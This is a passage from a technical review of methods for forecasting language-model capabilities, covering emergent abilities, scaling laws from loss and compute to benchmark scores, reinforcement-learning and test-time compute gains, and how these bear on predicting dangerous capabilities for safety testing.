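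In the real data, the probabilities of the right and wrong answers tended to rise together as compute grew. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. These variations do not simply cancel out across a benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another has no effect on accuracy if neither competes with the right answer, but can change it if one does.

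Schaeffer and colleagues also found that using the Brier score did not restore the lost correlation. This qualifies the advice in Schaeffer's 2023 paper that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting, because a metric can vary smoothly and still depend on something the forecaster has not modelled. However, the 2024 correlations are for individual questions, and a benchmark's average can still follow loss quite closely, as Du and colleagues saw on MMLU once the loss was below the threshold.

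### How many tasks scale smoothly

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how common irregular scaling is, using the results of Gadre and colleagues on 46 tasks. Scores followed a straight line on only 18 of the tasks (39%) when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential.

Scores on the other 28 tasks showed several irregular patterns. Some improved suddenly, some rose and then fell, and some fell throughout as the loss improved. Others were too noisy to follow a clear curve or showed no trend.

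The choice of text for measuring loss could also change the result, even though the models and their test scores stayed the same. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a situation, both groups followed the same curve when the team measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better, even at a worse loss. On CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, but measuring it on code reversed the order.

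The results also depended on the details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' results on ten of the tasks with those from a separate project by Magnusson and others. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores followed a clean curve in Magnusson's project but rose and fell in Gadre's, which used fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in Magnusson's project because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, but it did show one over Gadre's wider range.

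The BoolQ result suggests that better experiments would make some of the irregular tasks look regular. The 39% figure therefore describes one set of models and tests, and Lourie and colleagues say their conclusion applies to current practice. But the tasks came from well-known benchmarks, so a developer would need to check a new safety test at several model sizes before assuming that it will scale smoothly.

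In their 2026 work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues describe a more favourable result from Mayilvahanan and others. Models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have similar capabilities, even when their architectures and tokenizers differ. Two developers with different training data cannot assume that equal loss means similar capabilities.

### What each side concedes

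Wei and colleagues accepted from the start that scoring could hide gradual progress. On six emergent BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell as small models grew, even while their test scores stayed flat. They thought scoring was only part of the explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where a model does not have to get a long answer exactly right.

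*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* acknowledges that an ability has no fixed threshold in model size or compute. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, even though PaLM had used less training compute. Better training data may have been one reason. Wei's later reply to critics, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, still maintains that these abilities cannot easily be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models.

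Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The 2023 paper is more cautious and allows that large models may still have emergent abilities, some of which might truly appear abruptly.

By November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) had concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since sharp changes also appear in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. It remains unclear which jumps in behaviour come from real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. The experiments that separate these explanations most clearly use small models, which researchers can train many times, so the results give little indication of how often a dangerous skill will appear suddenly in a leading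 model.

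## Methods for forecasting task performance and how well they have done

Some skills appear without warning, but many test scores follow a curve closely enough for researchers to forecast them from smaller or earlier models. To check a forecasting method, researchers usually fit it to weaker models, predict the scores of stronger ones, and average the gaps between prediction and result. If the average error is 3 points, a model forecast to score 60% might score 57% or 63%.

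### From compute to loss to accuracy

The most common method has two steps. A developer forecasts the loss of a planned model from its compute, then converts that loss into a test score with a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k × (L − L₀)))

Here L is the loss and b is the score a model gets by guessing. The constant a is the most a model can gain over guessing, L₀ is the loss at which it reaches half that gain, and k controls how steep the curve is.

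An error in the first step carries over into the second, which adds its own. In the invented example used earlier for loss forecasts, the largest pilot run had a loss of 2.500, and the forecast for the planned run was 1.901 or 1.802, depending on the assumed floor. The table converts these losses into scores on a test with four options, using two different logistic curves:

| Loss | Score if k = 8 and L₀ = 2.00 | Score if k = 6 and L₀ = 1.83 |
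|---|---|---|
| 2.830 (second-largest pilot) | 25.1% | 25.2% |
| 2.500 (largest pilot) | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| 1.901 (planned run, higher forecast) | 77% | 55% |
| 1.802 (planned run, lower forecast) | 87% | 66% |

The curves differ by at most 0.1 points on the pilots, too little for a real test to detect, but their forecasts for the planned model range from 55% to 87%. A developer can choose between the curves only if at least one of its models already scores well above chance.

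Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, measured the error of the second step alone. They fitted a logistic curve for each of 66 tasks, using models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, and then gave the curves each new model's true loss instead of a forecast. The average error was still 3.56 points. On MMLU, the collection of exam questions, it was 3.6 points, barely better than the 3.9 points from always predicting the earlier models' average score. The error was about four times as large on model families with different data, sizes and architectures as on repeat runs of familiar models.

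Hu and colleagues did better with a small neural network trained to make the forecasts. It used the probabilities that a model gave to 256,000 separate tokens, along with the model's test scores during the first 20% of its training run, and its average error was 1.99 points. A version that used only the early test scores beat the logistic curve on nine of the ten benchmarks reported separately. Averaging the loss over all tokens evidently discards much of the information a forecaster needs. However, this method predicts the rest of a run that has already started, so it cannot help a developer who is still deciding whether to train a model.

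### When equal loss means equal skill

A logistic curve fitted to one group of models works for another only if the same loss leads to the same score in both. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined this with more than 6,000 saved copies of models. They measured each model's loss on ordinary text and its loss on the right answers to test questions. For any one training setup, the two losses followed a power law with a floor on each side:

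L_test = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

The two E terms are irreducible losses, and K and κ are fitted constants. The team then changed one part of the setup at a time to see whether the curve moved:

| Change | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Large |
| Tokenizer | Moderate |
| Architecture (a transformer or Mamba, a very different design) | Small |
| Model size, context length or optimiser settings | Almost none |

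Models with the same loss have about the same skill only if they were pretrained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues slightly overstated this result by describing it as holding across tokenizers too. A developer who changes the data mixture needs to refit the second step, from loss to task performance, even if the new models reach the same loss as the old ones.

The result concerns loss on the right answers, not accuracy. For example, Mamba models followed the curve closely on ARC-Challenge science questions but never scored better than chance. The models trained for this comparison were also small, at around 400 million parameters.

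### From compute directly to accuracy

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss altogether. The team, based at Apple, first rescales multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. The rescaled score Q then follows a power law of training compute C:

−ln Q = A / C^α

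Suppose a model scores 47.5% on a test with four options. Its rescaled score Q is 0.30, so −ln Q is 1.20. If α is 0.2, a model with 6.7 times the compute has a −ln Q of 0.82 and a Q of 0.44, which corresponds to 58% on the original test. OpenAI used a similar formula to forecast GPT-4's programming scores, but averaged the logarithm over individual problems, while Krajewski and colleagues take the logarithm of the whole benchmark's score.

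They ran 130 experiments, training models of up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. Most runs used one of a few fixed ratios of tokens to parameters, including 20 to 1. They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the benchmark scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

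On the same models, the average error was 1.5 points for this law and 4.4 to 4.7 points for two versions of the two-step method. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that build up from one step to the next. Meta had relied on the two-step method to forecast Llama 3's scores.

The team also extended the law to programming problems where a model gets several attempts. The negative logarithm of the pass rate falls as a power of the number of attempts, and falls faster for models with more training compute. They fitted this formula to smaller runs with up to 32 attempts and predicted the remaining results with an average error of 2.8 points. An attacker can also try many times, so this forecast may matter more to a tester than the score on a single attempt.

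A jump of 6.7 times is modest, and *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* tested how much further such forecasts can reach. It used progressively weaker models from the Pythia family to predict how often the largest one, with 12 billion parameters, would solve math word problems. The forecasts became reliable only when the largest model in the fit was trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. Forecasting the chance of solving a problem within 10,000 attempts required about a thirtieth.

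The direct law is also hard to apply to skills that have barely begun to appear. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. When they trained models only on C4, a collection of web pages, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, although the law still worked on eight general tasks. They studied only dense models that had not been post-trained.

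### Forecasts from many public models

Few outsiders can afford to train a series of models, but they can study the hundreds of public models that already exist. These models are hard to compare by compute because their developers use it with very different efficiency. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto addressed this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) by describing each model with a few underlying abilities instead of its compute.

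They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. Principal component analysis, a method for finding the weighted sums that capture most of the variation in a table of numbers, reduced the eight scores to three factors that explained about 97% of the differences between models. The first, which explained nearly 80%, is a general ability that counts every benchmark. The second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming. A logistic curve then converts the factors S₁, S₂ and S₃ into a score on some other task:

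score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)))

Within a model family, the general factor rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the slope varies widely between families. Ten times the compute raised it by 0.52 in Llama 2 and by only 0.17 in Pythia. Ruan and colleagues could therefore express any model's ability as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it, which is a form of effective compute.

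They tested the method on four tasks from the original list of emergent abilities, fitting it to weaker models and predicting stronger ones. The table shows the typical errors in points, as the square root of the average squared error, next to those of forecasts from training compute alone:

| Task | Forecast from compute | Forecast from ability factors |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
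| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

With data from dozens of models, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves. The forecast worked only if the weaker models scored at least slightly above chance. The team recorded its formulas in May 2024, and their predictions held up well when it checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

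Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well models work as agents, which take many actions in a row. They set aside the best-performing tenth of the models on each of two agent benchmarks and fitted the curve to the rest. The models set aside included GPT-4 on both benchmarks and Claude 2 on AgentBench. The typical error was 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 points on AgentBoard, which is encouraging but based on very few test cases. Programming skill had the most influence on the forecasts for both benchmarks.

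These results are weaker evidence about forecasting future models than they seem. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's score as an agent from its actual scores on simpler tests, which required GPT-4 to exist already. For a model that nobody has trained, a forecaster must also estimate the factors by extending the trend line for the model's family. This can add another source of error, especially if the developer has changed its methods.

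### The best score attainable with a given amount of compute

All the forecasts so far aim at a typical score, but a safety tester may want to know how good a model could become if someone post-trained it well. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate a capability boundary, the score that 98% of post-trained models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed. They model it with another S-shaped curve:

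boundary = y₀ + H / (1 + e^(−(a + b × log₁₀ C)))

Here y₀ is the lowest level of the boundary and H is how far it can rise. The data come from about 5,000 models on public leaderboards and over 2,000 that the team tested. To see whether the boundary lasts, the team fitted it to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, across four periods ending in March 2025.

| Benchmark | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | Change over time |
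|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 82.8% | Moved somewhat |
| BBH (varied difficult tasks) | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH Lvl 5 (the hardest competition problems in a larger set) | 53.9% | Kept rising |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | Stable |

"Stable" here means that the share of newer models below the old boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This is a loose standard, because twice as many models as intended could exceed the boundary and still meet it. But when the team tested later models, released up to March 2026 and missing from the leaderboard, the old boundary was still above the best scores on most tasks. The main exceptions were on MATH Lvl 5, mostly among models with the most compute.

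For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on MATH Lvl 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%. These estimates hold the number of parameters fixed but not the compute, so longer training of small models probably explains part of both increases.

Base models score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Lvl 5 and IFEval. Better post-training can therefore raise mathematics scores a lot without any new pretraining, while scores on knowledge tests depend more on the base model. Zhang and colleagues checked the boundary only at amounts of compute that earlier models had already covered. It forecasts the scores people will get from models at today's scale, and they have not shown that it works for larger training runs.

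### Fine-tuning to reveal a skill early

Every method so far needs some models that can already do the task a little. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got a signal from models that score no better than chance. They fine-tuned these models on examples of the task, and the skill appeared in weaker models (those with higher loss) than it does with ordinary prompting. With more examples, it appeared in even weaker models.

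They describe a test score as flat until the pretraining loss L falls to a threshold E, and as a rising straight line after that:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k × (ln D)^α + c

Researchers forecast when the skill will appear without fine-tuning by reducing D, the number of fine-tuning examples, to the handful in a normal prompt. In an example with invented numbers, α is 1, and a skill appears at a loss of 2.18 after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples and at 2.06 after fine-tuning on 500. Each tenfold reduction in examples lowers the loss threshold by about 0.12, so with five examples in a prompt, the model would need a loss of about 1.82.

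Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to saved copies of OpenLLaMA, an open model, with 3 billion parameters. They then used versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters to find where the skills really appeared. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss. By leaving out the more advanced copies, they also measured how much less compute the models in the fit could have than the first model with the skill:

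| Benchmark | How far ahead the forecast worked, in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

This method also depends on the pretraining data. The second version of OpenLLaMA differs from the first only in its training text, but it began to do well on MMLU at a higher loss, even when the team measured both versions' loss on the same text. The method correctly predicted which version would improve first.

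Snell and colleagues then made a forecast they could not check. Llama 2 solved 0.04% of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, with 7 or 13 billion parameters and 0.16% with 70 billion. They predicted that the skill would appear at a loss 0.15 below the largest model's, or at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The forecast assumes that Meta would have kept the same training data. By their estimate, a tolerance of 0.1 in the loss is not especially strict, since a gap of 0.15 separates a model with 70 billion parameters from one more than four times as large.

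Nobody yet knows why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change inside the model or only bring out an ability the model already had. Snell and colleagues expect the method to work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. They did not test models trained on the outputs of larger ones.

### Trends in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Another approach ignores how models were built and extends their scores through time. This requires a scale that lasts longer than any single benchmark, since models soon reach the top of each one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges many benchmarks by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test. The chance that model i succeeds on test j depends on the distance between the two:

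chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j × (θ_i − b_j)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates weaker from stronger models. Models can then be compared on one scale even if they were given different tests. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is set at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The earlier growth rate is less certain because older models took fewer of the tests that today's models take. The uncertainty range for the original GPT-4 spans 18 points, from 115 to 133, compared with 7 points for Gemini 3 Pro, which led the index at the end of 2025.

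Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, an index of mathematics tests, METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time) and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each one to the early data, predicting the next six months, adding one more result and repeating. Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. On the other three, the best forecasts came from separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep.

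The steeper line fits past results, but a forecaster could not have drawn it in mid-2024, because OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until that September. Several other accelerating curves fit almost as well, so how fast progress will be remains uncertain. The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well.

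Scores have since risen above the trend again. From September 2024, the best ECI score rose by about 14 points a year. At that rate, it would have risen from Gemini 3 Pro's 154 in November 2025 to about 168 a year later. Instead, *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, was already above the projection. About a week later, Epoch AI found that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record.

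### How forecasters have done

Forecasters can combine all these methods with their own judgement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts from a survey with the actual results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best model reached 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

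Forecasts over a longer period did worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who read their six-month predictions as meaning six to 18 months would have done quite well.

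Todd was also too cautious. In March 2025, Todd correctly expected pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and better agent software to keep driving progress. But Todd extrapolated existing trends to forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026, and models had already reached 94% by September.

One period of rapid progress cannot show that company leaders are generally the best forecasters. Anyone who tended to predict fast progress would have looked accurate over these 18 months, and company leaders have a commercial interest in optimism. But they also see unreleased models, which may give them a real advantage.

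### Forecasting a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability is harder to forecast than a benchmark score. Testers often keep the questions secret and may have only a few dozen tasks, each of which takes experts days to write. If a model succeeds on half of 30 independent tasks, its score has a standard error of 9 percentage points, several times the average error of the best forecasting methods on large benchmarks. A developer may have run the test on only three or four models, and other developers may never have run it.

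If a developer's recent models sometimes succeed at the task, the direct law is probably the best choice. The developer can run the secret test on its own smaller models and forecast how a model with perhaps ten times the compute will perform, as long as the data and training methods stay similar. It should also allow for post-training, which this law leaves out. If the full task is too hard, the developer can forecast progress on its stages, but a model that succeeds at every stage may still fail the whole task.

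The observational method is a better option for outsiders, because only the target test has to be secret. Ruan and colleagues got nearly the same forecasts from 12 well-chosen models as from 47, so a government institute could run its own test on a dozen public models and take their scores on other tests from leaderboards. The institute would need harder benchmarks than the eight from 2024, because leading models now score too close to the maximum on those to be told apart. The method would also miss a skill that comes from specialised training and has little to do with general ability.

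Fitting a capability boundary takes hundreds or thousands of models, so nobody can fit one to a secret test. Boundaries on other tests can still suggest how quickly a forecast will go out of date. Hacking resembles mathematics in that a computer can often check whether an attempt worked, so the best attainable score may keep rising at the same compute. Biological knowledge may behave more like GPQA or MMLU-Pro, where the boundary has been stable. This is only an analogy, but it and the large forecasting error on Cybench both suggest that an old forecast for cyberattacks will go out of date sooner than one for biology.

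When no model can do the task at all, fine-tuning is the only one of these methods that gives any evidence of whether a later model will. It requires access to the model's weights and at least a few hundred worked examples, which for a biological weapon would be dangerous to write down. Even a fourfold lead in compute would give only three to seven months' warning at the growth rates in effective compute estimated earlier. If fine-tuning reveals the skill, the developer has good reason to prepare safeguards before training the next model. The skill could still appear in that model even if fine-tuning doesn't reveal it, because the examples may have been too few or the task may combine more skills than fine-tuning can teach.

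## Gains from reinforcement learning and from computation at test time

Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can bring out a skill early. Developers now do something similar on a far larger scale when they train pretrained models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. This can raise test scores by as much as several years of earlier progress did, while the pretraining loss stays the same. Users can raise scores further by letting the finished model work longer or make more attempts.

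### How reinforcement learning raises ability

In a common method, the model writes 16 answers to the same problem. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then compares each reward with the group's average. If four answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

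The base model's loss does not reflect the gain from reinforcement learning. Measuring the loss again afterwards would not capture it either, because loss depends on how well a model predicts what people wrote, including their mistakes. Suppose people solve a type of problem with an unreliable method 90% of the time and a reliable one 10% of the time. A model that predicts their text well will use the reliable method about 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning can raise that to nearly 100%, although the model then predicts the original text less well.

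Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that a model used fewer different strategies after reinforcement learning. They trained a Qwen3 base model with 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems, then compared 16 answers from before training with 16 from after it on each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies, while the trained model used a strategy based on binary search all 16 times.

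About 13% of the trained model's answers followed a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence that the trained model had learned new strategies, because a strategy the base model used 2% of the time would have a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

The training always improved performance in mathematics, but its effects on other subjects were hard to predict. When Cheng and colleagues trained one of Google's Gemma models on the same problems, its scores on many other tasks moved in the opposite direction from Qwen's. A developer who changes the problems used in reinforcement learning therefore has to repeat tests in areas that seem unrelated to those problems.

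### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, made the first large study of how these gains grow with compute, using more than 400,000 hours of work on graphics chips (GPU-hours). Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, of which they kept back 1,000 for measuring progress. The pass rate R on those problems followed an S-shaped curve:

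R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. With invented values of R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, B = 1 and C_mid = 4,000 GPU-hours, the formula gives:

| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Gain from the row above, in points |
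|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28.0% | |
| 4,000 | 40.0% | 12.0 |
| 16,000 | 52.0% | 12.0 |
| 64,000 | 57.6% | 5.6 |
| 256,000 | 59.4% | 1.8 |

Well past the curve's midpoint, the gap to the ceiling shrinks as a power law of compute, much as excess loss does in pretraining. But a pretraining law describes separate models that grow along with their data, while this curve tracks one model training on the same set of problems. The curve's ceiling applies only to that model, those problems and that training method.

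Small technical choices can change the ceiling substantially. The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Khatri and colleagues reduced this mismatch by using more precise arithmetic in the last layer, which raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Other choices, such as how to average results within a batch, mostly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

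Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the performance it could eventually reach. Larger batches had the same two effects. As in pretraining, a developer who compares methods only in short runs can therefore choose the wrong one. A much larger starting model, Llama 4 Scout, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the compute for reinforcement learning.

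The forecasts in this study were accurate but covered a short range. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the pass rate at 100,000, and for Scout a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss spanned a factor of 10,000 in compute and used separate, smaller models, whereas these forecasts needed data from the first part of the run itself. They also predicted performance on problems of the same kind as the training problems. With small batches, scores on other benchmarks stopped improving early while the pass rate on the held-back problems was still rising.

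Researchers have not settled on one formula for the gains from reinforcement learning. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted a power law to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and used it to forecast how a 72-billion-parameter model would learn mathematics. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the advantage levelled off. With the same compute, the 32-billion-parameter model initially outperformed the 72-billion-parameter model because it could take more training steps. According to *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), the best model size, batch size and learning rate all follow power laws of training compute.

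Cheng and colleagues derived conditions under which an S-shaped law and a simpler log-linear law each approximate part of a training run. When they used such curves to predict later performance, the accuracy depended on the training problems and on the test. A good fit so far is therefore weak evidence of where performance will level off. Khatri and colleagues left it to future work to find a law that combines reinforcement learning with pretraining compute and model size. A developer would need such a law to forecast a finished model's ability before training it.

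### Equal loss, unequal ability

In December 2026, Kaplan published the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models and set them, along with OpenAI's, against scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The following figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
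| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only losses from the same company are comparable (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026).

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss hardly changed, but the score rose by 22 points. Epoch AI estimates that non-reasoning models improve by 6 points a year, a rate at which a 22-point gain would take more than three and a half years. The extra training compute can be small. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. OpenAI increased its compute for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

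GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and neither was a reasoning model. It scored 12 points lower than o3, which was a reasoning model, despite having a clearly lower loss. So better pretraining raised ability, but reinforcement learning raised it more. A limit based only on loss, if applied to both GPT-4.5 and o3, would have stopped GPT-4.5 first.

Loss and score are also only loosely connected in recent models. From Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.011, more than five times as much, and the score rose by 4.8 points. 机器之心 also reports that METR found no acceleration in the capabilities index comparable to the acceleration in OpenAI's loss since early 2026.

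Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. If earlier models with a certain loss scored 127 on the index, a developer can expect a new model with the same loss and similar training data to reach about that score after ordinary post-training. How much higher it could score depends on training that has not yet happened. The lower bound applies only to general ability, because the index averages many benchmarks and reinforcement learning can make a model worse at particular tasks.

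These comparisons do not isolate reinforcement learning, because o1 and o3 also write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more test-time compute and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. The one measure on which it found no acceleration was its WeirdML index, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Those limits may have hidden some of the gains, and there was also little earlier data to compare with.

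### Success in several attempts

The simplest way to spend more compute on a task is to try it again. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
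| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

A test with one attempt per task would probably miss a skill with a 1% success rate, but someone who makes 100 attempts would more likely than not succeed at least once. They would still have to recognise the success, which is easy when the task is to open a locked account but hard when it is to design a drug. In a real attack, failed attempts may also alert the target.

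The formula applies to one task at a time, so an average score for one attempt does not determine the score for many attempts. Suppose a model averages 5% on a benchmark. If it has a 5% chance of solving every task, it will solve about 99% of them within 100 attempts at each. If it always solves the same 5% of tasks and never solves the others, it will still score 5% after 100 attempts.

Reinforcement learning can raise the score for one attempt and lower it for many. In this invented example, a model becomes more reliable on one problem but drops the rare strategy that sometimes solved another:

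| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 50% | 90% |
| Success rate on problem B | 1% | 0% |
| Average score, one attempt each | 25.5% | 45% |
| Average score, 1,024 attempts each | almost 100% | 50% |

Cheng and colleagues saw this pattern often, especially in mathematics, but they also saw the reverse on a planning task called BoxNet. The base Qwen model rarely solved it, and training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. On a set of programming contests, whether the score for many attempts rose or fell depended on whether the training problems included code as well as mathematics. Testers who want to know what a determined attacker could do have to measure success over many attempts directly, and they may find that an earlier version of the model was more dangerous.

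### Longer attempts and larger token budgets

A model can also spend its tokens on one long attempt, trying things, checking the results and fixing its mistakes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how scores rise with the token budget for such attempts. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limit. When the text became too long for a model to read at once, the software replaced earlier parts with a summary. The models could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the software reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it reported only that it had saved the answer.

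Scores on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) and TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) kept rising well beyond the usual budgets for computation at test time. Newer models generally gained more. Repeated attempts raised scores on every benchmark, and feedback on whether the answers were right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and a set of software repairs. An ordinary user asking a hard factual question can't provide that feedback, so scores obtained with it overstate what the user would get, but a hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked.

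Several short attempts helped most on questions that a model answers without tools. They helped least in environments that keep the results of earlier steps, because each new attempt has to start over. Breaking into a large network is a task of this kind, so a tester who allows many short attempts may still miss what a model could achieve in one long attempt.

Much of the evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), where McFadyen and several of her co-authors work. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests the institute ran with Irregular, a company that evaluates AI security. AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt, and models solved about 8% of its tasks only after using more than 10 million. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling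 of the budget added about the same number of percentage points.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If the trend continued, 100 million tokens would bring the success rate to about 35%. A developer might therefore find the same model reassuring when it is tested with 2 million tokens but not with 100 million.

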